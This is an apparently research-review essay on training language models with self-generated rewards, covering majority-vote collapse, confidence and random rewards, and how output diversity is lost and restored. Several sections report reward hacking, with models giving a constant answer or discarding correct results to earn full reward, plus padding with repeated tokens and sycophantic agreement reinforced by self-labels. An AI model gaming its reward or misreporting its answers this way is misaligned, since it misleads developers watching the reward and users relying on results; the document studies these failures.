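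After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every problem with a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, 1. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped towards its maximum, and the model's KL divergence from the original also jumped. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Repeated training on the same problems can't have started this decline, because at 16 problems per step, the model had trained on only about 37% to 55% of the DAPO set when its accuracy peaked. A check for falling entropy across the whole text wouldn't have caught the decline either, because the final answers had lost all their variety while the tokens before them had become more random.

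The collapse increases the model's reward. Suppose the most common answer to a hard problem appears in 30% of the samples. The average reward is then 0.3, and raising it by solving such problems more reliably takes a lot of learning. If the model answers 1 to every problem, all its samples match and it earns the full reward, the same as if it always answered correctly. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give a constant answer when doing so is easier than learning the mathematics.

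The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, which was too small to prevent this. At that weight, the exact solution multiplies the majority's odds by $e^{1000}$.

The voting arithmetic alone predicts that each question will settle on its own initial majority answer, so it doesn't explain why the model ends up answering 1 to every question. Since 1 can't have been the initial majority for most DAPO problems, the majorities must have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's assumption. Plausibly, a habit of answering 1 spreads through the shared weights. The answer 1 would become the majority first on hard problems, where a few extra samples are enough, and rewarding it there would make it more likely on all the others. In this way, a rare behaviour that is the same on every prompt can displace thousands of different majority answers.

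Other models collapsed in similar ways. Qwen3-14B-Base, which is larger and less specialised, also lost its gains on DAPO. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority vote itself fell sharply for three Qwen models trained on MATH. A variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the clearest examples, from Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions. After 846 training steps, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward. The model could still do the science, at least on these questions, but training had taught it not to report the result.

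### Why small sets of questions are safer

Test-time reinforcement learning, one proposed use of majority-vote rewards, avoids most of this trouble. The model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Shafayat and colleagues did this with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but it didn't give every problem the same answer, and accuracy didn't collapse. Its final accuracy was modestly higher than that of a majority vote by the original model.

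*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* varied the number of training problems while holding the number of updates at 600. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems from DAPO and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions.

This is surprising after the supervised experiments, where training on the same answers twice caused most of the sharpening. Here the model trained on the 32 problems 600 times each, and on the largest set of about 16,000 only slightly more than once. The difference comes from the reward, which counts each response's score only relative to the other responses to the same question. Once all the samples agree, they earn the same reward and the question provides no training signal. With a small set, the model soon reaches that point on every question, and training practically stops. A large set keeps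 supplying questions on which the samples still disagree, so the model can always gain more reward by giving more consistent answers to any question.

Choosing easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, they saw no collapse in three passes through the data. The reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left little to gain by cheating. They could select these problems without the answer key, by measuring how often the original model's answers to the same problem matched.

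In another experiment, the original model voted once on every problem, and its majority answers served as the labels throughout training. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. Training was much more stable and about as effective. The original majority can still be wrong, but the model can't get a new answer rewarded merely by repeating it.

### Can training correct a wrong majority?

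Training a model on its own majority answers can change a wrong majority to a right one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on the 500 problems in MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority must therefore have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 problems.

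Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of questions. Each update adds up the contributions from all the questions in the batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, and the other questions accounted for the rest. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, and the effect of many wrong labels depends on whether they change the weights in the same direction.

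Suppose a batch contains 76 wrong labels, each adding an error of size 1. The errors sum to 76 if they all point the same way, but if their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{76}$, or 8.7. The useful updates share a direction, so their sum grows faster than that of the errors as the batch gets larger. In one real batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of these, as estimated from the gradients.

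Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by corrupting true labels in two ways. When they flip each 0/1 reward $r$ at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ drops out, because only differences between responses to the same question matter. The expected update shrinks but keeps its direction. With 30% of the labels flipped, it is 40% as large. In the other version, they flipped about as many labels, but chose the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine between the corrupted update and the true one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means that training would make the model worse. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

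| Labels flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The errors in majority-vote labels behaved like random errors. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the update computed from majority-vote labels pointed in the same direction as the update computed from the true labels, within the margin of error.

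In one training run, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 20 steps on other problems, then tested on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Its majority answer had been wrong on 66 of these before training. Training corrected 13 of them, about three times as many as drawing new random samples without training would have changed. Of the majority answers that were right before training, 4.4% became wrong.

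On the full set of 500, single-answer accuracy rose by 24 percentage points, but majority-vote accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, to 77%. With true labels, the gains were 26 and 10 points. Training on the vote therefore mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting, as the simple arithmetic predicts. The corrected majorities are a small exception.

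These results don't rule out a later collapse. After step 15, the entropy of the model's outputs rose sharply, and the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model also produced increasingly random text, though only after many more updates. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from different steps were slightly aligned, so over a long run they add up a little faster than random errors would.

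Wilson and colleagues recommend using labels from the current model, because labels from the original model produced much less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues found fixed labels comparably effective and much more stable. The length of training may explain the difference. Labels from the current model help while it is improving, but over hundreds of steps they also allow changes in the model to change which answers count as correct.

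This research is less reassuring about sycophancy than about mathematics. Arithmetic mistakes differ from problem to problem, so they can cancel, but agreeing with the user is the same kind of mistake on every prompt. If most of a model's samples endorse a false claim, the majority vote labels endorsement as correct. These errors would all push training in the same direction, so a larger batch would not remove them. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect self-generated labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions. None of these experiments used a majority vote on a behavioural trait, but the theory gives good reason to expect a 60% lean towards agreement to grow.

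### Rewarding confidence

A developer can skip the vote and reward the model's confidence directly. Entropy-minimisation training, for example, rewards responses that make the model's output less uncertain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, cite two papers that optimised entropy directly and reported substantial gains in reasoning without any check on correctness. They also give an approximate formula for how one small update changes entropy,

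$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y \mid x),\, A(x,y)\big)$$

where $A$ is a response's reward relative to the other responses. If likely responses earn more than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. A reward for confidence guarantees this by design. A majority vote usually has the same effect, because the answers it rewards are the common ones.

Models trained on confidence rewards also improve at first and then get worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested five self-rewards, including majority vote, under many training settings. Nearly all of them eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Models trained to minimise entropy often padded their answers with repeated tokens. Once a model has started repeating itself, the next repetition is almost certain, so padding lowers average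 uncertainty without improving the answer.

In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, confidence rewards matched the true update less well than the vote did. INTUITOR, a method that rewards a model's certainty about its own text, had a cosine of 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A version that controls for length reached 0.97 there, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. A preference for confident answers pushes the update in the same direction on every question, so its errors add up. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a cycle in which a confidently wrong model overrates its own mistake, training reinforces the mistake, and the next rating is based on even greater confidence. The paper attributes this partly to self-rewards overrating wrong answers more than they underrate correct ones.

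### Random rewards and the spread of one reasoning style

A style of reasoning can spread even when the reward is random and so, unlike a majority vote, doesn't depend on what the model answered. The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards, and even with rewards that tended to favour wrong answers. Its mathematics scores still improved substantially, and it used code in its reasoning more often. OLMo 2, which had different training data, responded differently.

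A random reward doesn't favour good styles over bad ones, so code reasoning can't have grown by earning more reward for better answers. Something in the model's existing habits or in the training procedure must have favoured it. The model's scores went up, so code may also have been a good style for it, and the Qwen result alone can't show whether training favours the most common style or the best one. Zhao and colleagues reached the related conclusion in *Echo Chamber* (2025) that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. Clay and colleagues object that such work describes the outcome without isolating its cause.

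They ran their own random-reward experiments to find out when a model's habits take over, using a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems and a broad set of 10,000 varied prompts. Training on the narrow set improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in *Spurious Rewards*. When the model was trained on the broad set, its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high, and it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

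OLMo 3 is a more useful case because the favoured behaviour was a bad one. After training on the 100 mathematics problems, its entropy fell slightly, meaning it became more certain, but its score on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and on following instructions fell by only two or three points. With the broad set, entropy rose and all three scores collapsed after about 400 steps.

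Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on narrow prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies are good. The OLMo result fits this only partly, because a model that solves 86% of school arithmetic problems already has good tendencies there, and strengthening them should have kept the score high. The broad prompt set was also 100 times larger than the narrow one, so the model repeated the narrow prompts far more often. Clay and colleagues attribute the narrowing to this repetition. We can't tell from their experiment what training on a broad set of 100 prompts would do.

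### Does clipping favour likely tokens?

With a random reward, a response is as likely to get a push up as a push down, so the pushes should cancel on average. By Chen and colleagues' account, Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining tilt to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability relative to its old value. The upper limit is

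$$\pi_{\text{new}} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token above about 83% never reaches the limit, because 1.2 times its probability would be more than 100%. The limit therefore blocks some of the increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. On this explanation, a model that often reasons in code does so more and more, even though nothing rewards code.

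Chen and colleagues dispute that this explains the better scores. They derive an upper bound on the total effect of clipping and argue that clipping gives the model no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. The bound grows as the smallest token probability shrinks, so it is loose for real language models, which give some tokens extremely low probabilities. Their experiments are more persuasive. They report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, and that lower entropy did not by itself improve performance.

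They agree that clipping lowers entropy and makes a model more deterministic, but reject the claim that this leads to higher accuracy. So clipping may well help a common reasoning style to spread, whether or not the style is any good. Clipping can't be the only influence on entropy, since random rewards on broad prompts raised entropy in Clay and colleagues' runs.

Memorisation could instead explain the scores. Chen and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found signs that Qwen-Math had seen many MATH-500 problems during its original training. Random rewards could then help the model recall memorised solutions, which would be among its most likely responses. If so, the case would be a poor example of better reasoning, but likely responses would still have become more common.

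Memorisation also weakens the evidence on majority votes, because the rise from 66.4% to 85.2% came from the same model family on the same test. Chen and colleagues' gains with Llama suggest that memorisation doesn't explain everything. But Chen and colleagues also cite researchers who found that random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm, so it is unclear how general the gains are.

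### Changing how common a behaviour is before training

Clay and colleagues deliberately changed models' starting habits, which all the studies above take as given. They chose a film quotation as the target behaviour and measured how often each model produced it. They then made one version produce it more often by fine-tuning on a mixture that contained the quotation, and suppressed it to 0% in another. Finally, they trained every version with a reward for producing the exact quotation.

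| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Raised, before | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |

All the suppressed versions stayed at 0%. The starting probability mattered so much because a model is rewarded only when it produces the quotation. At 0.3%, about nine in ten batches of 32 samples would not contain it. Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a complete failure, but the share of its samples containing the quotation grew about twentyfold, so it may just have needed more training.

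In Qwen2-7B, the quotation started at 3.5%, far from a majority, and grew until it had almost completely replaced other behaviours. A majority-vote reward would have scored it as wrong and pushed it towards zero. Which behaviour grew depended on the reward, as the covariance theorem implies.

A more informative reward can make up for a low starting probability. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in about 4% of its attempts. Training with a reward only for the correct final answer raised this to 10%. When a judge model also gave credit for five intermediate steps, the success rate reached 92%, and some solutions combined partial steps in new ways. The version with the correct answer suppressed still never solved the problem, but it relearned some of the steps, and its average reward rose to about 0.6.

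## Are minority behaviours lost, or only made rarer?

In Clay and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning could make a rare film quotation almost universal, but it never restored the quotation in models that didn't produce it at all. It therefore matters whether self-training makes a minority behaviour rare or removes it, because a rare behaviour can return when the reward or the data change, but a missing one has to be reintroduced from another source. A single variety score often can't distinguish rarity from loss.

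### Fewer kinds of output, or a less even spread

Ecologists distinguish a habitat's richness (how many species live there) from its evenness (how equally the animals divide among the species). The same distinction applies to a model's outputs. If a model's split between two behaviours goes from 60/40 to 99/1, its evenness has dropped, but its richness hasn't changed because it still has both behaviours.

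Rényi entropy is a family of measures that can emphasise either property. For outcomes with non-zero probabilities $p_i$, the entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

The effective number of types, $2^{H_\alpha}$, is the number of equally likely types that would have the same entropy. At order 0 every type counts equally, however rare, so the effective number is the number of types. At order 2 it is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The sum is the chance that two random replies are of the same type, and a type with a 1% share adds only 0.0001 to it. Shannon entropy, the measure in the earlier sections, is the limit of $H_\alpha$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

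The two orders can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has six ways of responding to a false claim and loses three of them in training:

| | Agree | Correct | Ask a question | Decline | Joke | Change the subject | Number of types (order 0) | Effective number (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6 | 2.4 |
| After | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2.9 |

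Half the behaviours have been lost, but a researcher who measured diversity only at order 2 would report that the model had become more varied. When the split between two behaviours changes from 60/40 to 99/1, the number of types stays at 2, but the effective number at order 2 falls from 1.9 to 1.0.

Counting types has its own problem, because a finite sample can miss a rare behaviour that the model still has.

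### What disappears over repeated rounds

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known statement of the worry that minority behaviours are lost. It reported that models repeatedly trained on generated data lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare outputs. Later experiments support part of this, but the rarest outputs are not always the ones lost.

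Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds in a continued loop, with five runs per setting. Srivastava varied only how the training text was sampled, and generated test samples from every model with the same sampling settings. The table shows the runs without truncation, with each figure as a multiple of the original model's value. Perplexity is measured on human-written text that the models had not trained on, and higher is worse.

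| Training temperature | Number of different words | Effective number of words (order 2) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 11.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.85 | 29 | 8.1 |
| 1.25 | 2.7 | 98 | 45 |

At a temperature of 1, the model lost 43% of its words, while the effective number of words at order 2 nearly doubled. The increase came from the most common words. "The" fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%, and when Srivastava removed the 50 most common words, variety fell at every order. The higher score isn't evidence of recovery, because a text with so few uses of "the" may just be less grammatical.

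Whether the vocabulary appears to have shrunk or grown also depends on how much text is measured. In the first 13,000 words of each sample, the trained model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original, but in samples of up to 1,000 words it used more distinct words in all five runs.

These results only roughly fit the neutral account of copying. With exact copying, variety at every order above 0 would switch from falling to rising at a temperature of exactly 1. In the experiment, variety at order 2 switched at about 0.96, Shannon entropy at 1.00, and the number of different words at 1.04. These small differences were enough to remove two fifths of the vocabulary. Srivastava does not isolate the causes, which could include finite samples or imperfect training. Truncation did far more damage, and with a top-p of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, the model lost 95% of its words.

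In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Ming Liu (2026) counted grammatical features instead of words. Five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters each trained on 3,000 of its own texts per round, for ten rounds in a continued loop. In GPT-2, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more common, hedges such as "perhaps" 44%, and dashes 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The usual measures of complexity also rose, because the sentences had longer words and deeper parse trees.

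A feature's initial rarity only weakly predicted whether it would decline. Connectives started at about 1.6 per 1,000 tokens and more than doubled, while passives started at 5.6 and fell by more than half. Ming Liu proposes that structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a feature needs, matters more. "However" can go into almost any sentence, but a passive needs an auxiliary verb and a rearranged clause, and the model can go wrong at each step. Across all five models, a feature's depth had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how fast it declined, compared with 0.23 for its starting frequency. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text in every round, the correlation with depth was practically zero.

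The evidence for depth is weaker than the pooled figure suggests. In GPT-2 alone the correlation was 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 17 features, and it averaged only 0.14 in three shorter repeats. Results for individual features also differed between models. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44%, and parentheses became eight times as common. All the prompts were the openings of plain statements, so the texts may have drifted towards essays, which contain few questions. Irregular past tenses fell by 52% while regular ones rose by 80%, but the irregular forms count as "deep" only because they tended to occur in embedded clauses. This shift looks more like the result that Guo and colleagues attributed to iterated learning.

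The growth of surface features also seems to depend on the sampling settings. The main runs used a temperature of 0.9, truncation and a penalty on repeated words. When Ming Liu sampled from the unmodified probabilities for five rounds, clause-level features fell by about 27%, and surface features fell by 11% instead of growing.

Most of these features became rarer without disappearing. Exclamation marks fell the most, by 99.3%. From a starting rate of about one per 1,000 tokens, that fall would leave roughly five in the 768,000 tokens of a round. At that rate, a round of only 30 answers, as in some of Roe and colleagues' loops, would almost certainly contain none.

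### How much variety one round of post-training removes

A single pass through ordinary post-training can remove more variety than many rounds of careful copying. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks, and measured variety as the average distance between vectors representing the answers' meanings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

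| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of variety more to the composition of the training data than to the training method. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost more of its variety in DPO. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two data sets differed in many ways besides the number of sources, and Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. The experiment also didn't test self-distillation, since other models wrote the examples.

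On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was writing much the same story in different words, so a test that counts distinct phrases would have shown a large gain in variety.

Some of the lost variety had come from wrong answers, so losing it was desirable. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so the correct answers had become more alike.

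The loss is harder to interpret on contested questions, where there is no answer key to separate errors from minority views. Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about values, but its answers still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions were surviving minority views or inconsistency.

### Why a sharpened model can win at one attempt and lose at many

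For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts) follows directly:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test.

A hypothetical test with equal numbers of easy and hard problems shows how the ranking of a base model and its sharpened version can reverse. The base model solves each easy problem in 60% of attempts and each hard one in 5%. Sharpening raises the success rate on easy problems to 99%, because the right answer was already the most common one. On the hard problems, a wrong answer was the most common, so sharpening lowers the success rate to either 0.1% or zero.

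| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.5% | 70% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sharpened, hard problems at 0.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 55% | 100% |
| Sharpened, hard problems at 0% | 49.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The sharpened models score higher than the base model with one or two attempts, but lower from the third attempt on. The two sharpened models score almost the same up to ten attempts, although one can no longer solve hard problems and the other still solves them, but rarely. Telling them apart takes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

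Yue and colleagues (2025) made this pattern a central issue in research on reasoning with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. According to Karouzos and colleagues, that paper found that base models outperform models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers when both get many attempts. One interpretation is that this training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and pushes out some rare ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion and argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Both positions can hold if the result depends on the training recipe. Clay and colleagues' mathematics experiment suggests that it may, since a reward for intermediate steps produced solutions that combined steps in new ways.

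Karouzos and colleagues found that the ranking of two trained models, Think and Instruct, reversed on HumanEval when each had more attempts. With one attempt, Think solved 87.7% of the problems and Instruct 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at 16 attempts is about four problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, every version solved between 94% and 97% within 16 attempts, although with one attempt the base model solved 56% and Think 93%. Training there made the model more reliable without much reducing the share of problems it could solve within 16 attempts.

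### What a higher temperature can restore

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Srivastava restates a proof that it always raises a token distribution's order-2 entropy, unless the tokens are already equally likely. A higher temperature can therefore bring back a behaviour that training has made rare, but in practice it can't bring back one that has fallen to the level of noise.

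Suppose a model chooses its opening from 50,000 possible tokens. It opens with agreement 99% of the time and with a correction 1% of the time. Each of the other tokens is nonsense and has a probability of one in a trillion. Sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales them all to sum to 1. The correction then appears 8.7% of the time and nonsense 4.4% of the time. Raising the temperature recovers the minority behaviour but also produces some garbled replies, which truncation could remove.

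Now suppose further training reduces the correction's probability to one in a trillion, the same as each nonsense token's. That is still above zero, but a higher temperature now raises the correction and all the nonsense tokens equally. The correction can never appear more than about once in 50,000 replies, and at temperatures high enough to approach that rate, almost every other reply is nonsense. Truncation no longer helps either, because it can't separate the correction from the nonsense.

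If a developer truncates with a top-p of 0.95 before raising the temperature, even the 1% behaviour cannot be sampled, because no temperature can restore a token that the sampler has already excluded.

Higher temperatures during training have similar limits. With a top-p of 0.6, Srivastava raised the training temperature from 1.00 to 1.18, which reduced the loss of order-2 entropy after nine rounds from 1.49 to 1.26 bits. But the model still lost about 95% of its words, and its perplexity on human text rose to 37 times the original value, compared with 12 times at a temperature of 1.00.

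Part of the loss sometimes comes from the sampler rather than the model. Liu and Han took the StableLM-2-1.6B model that had collapsed under a replayed random seed and gave each reply its own seed, without further training. The new seeds restored most of the variety, raising the share of unique four-word sequences in the output from 15% to 82%. However, the phrase that had appeared in every reply still appeared in 46% of them. It never appeared in the output of a model trained without the replayed seed, so the loop had changed the weights to make the phrase more likely.

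### Bringing variety back with prompts and new data

A developer can also prompt the model differently, using verbalized sampling, which J. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Instead of requesting a single response, the developer requests several possible responses with a probability for each. A model that agrees with the user in 99% of single replies may still include a correction in a list of five, because asking for a list changes the probabilities of what the model writes. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only reveal behaviours that the model still has.

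*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also suggests why preference training makes such a method necessary. It reports that human raters tend to prefer responses to which the base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct responses. Suppose this preference adds $\lambda$ times the log-probability to the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then raises every probability to the power $1+\lambda/\beta$, so human ratings can sharpen a model just as a self-reward would. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 6, and a 60/40 split between two responses becomes 92/8.

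Changing the prompt does not always make a model's answers more varied. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but on nearly every task the answers were no more varied than before.

Fine-tuning on outside data can do more, since the data can contain behaviours that the model no longer produces. Supervised training pushes hardest on the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability. In the earlier example where one score controls agreement, the push from each correction grows from 0.6 at 60% agreement to nearly 1 at 99.99%.

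Skobelev and colleagues tested this with three large opinion surveys, in a single round of fine-tuning. They had four small models answer survey questions in the role of people from particular demographic groups. They then divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

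Fine-tuning on a little data can move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that level, but its ratio on one of the surveys rose to 2.2 early on, before more data brought it back down. Fine-tuning can also reduce variety. On programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote more varied code than people did, and training on human programs made their code less varied. Models therefore moved towards their training data whether they started with less variety than the data or more.

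The ratio is a poor measure of minority behaviours, however. If 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a model with the reverse split has the same chance of giving two matching answers, so it would score 1. An answer that 1% of people give barely affects the ratio, so a model could match the human level at order 2 and still never give that answer. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in matching probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, but the gap can be small even when the two distributions are far apart.

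Model-written data can restore some variety too, if it comes from broad enough sources. When Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned the narrowed Think model on the Instruct data, the model typically regained about 40% of its lost variety.

Mixing a small amount of human text into each round helps limit the damage. Srivastava ran four versions of the loop on a GPT-2 model already adapted to human text. When each round included 10% human text, perplexity rose to only 1.6 times its starting value, the smallest increase of the four. With a top-p of 0.8 and no human text, it rose to 43.5 times. The comparison isn't exact, because the mixed version used a milder top-p of 0.95 and trained for more steps.

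Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, slowed the loss without any human text, by selecting the model's most varied outputs. For each position $i$ in a document of $n$ words, the method finds $\Lambda_i$, the length of the shortest phrase starting there that has not occurred earlier in the document. Repetitive text has long repeated passages, so these lengths are large. The score is

$$\hat H_K = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}$$

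For a document of 1,500 words with an average $\Lambda_i$ of 10, it comes to about 1.1 bits per word.

Mitchell trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six rounds in a continued loop. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents, and 40 of them became training data. By the end, the model trained on the 40 highest-scoring documents used 42% more distinct three-word phrases and 30% more distinct words than a model trained on a random 40. Selecting documents by the model's own uncertainty gave no significant improvement. The statistical tests compare documents, but each method had only one chain of models, so some of the difference could be luck.

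This result agrees with the covariance theorem. But the score measures repetition within a document, not differences between documents, so 80 varied essays that all agree with the user would score well. Once none of the 80 documents contains a correction, the filter can't restore one to the training data.
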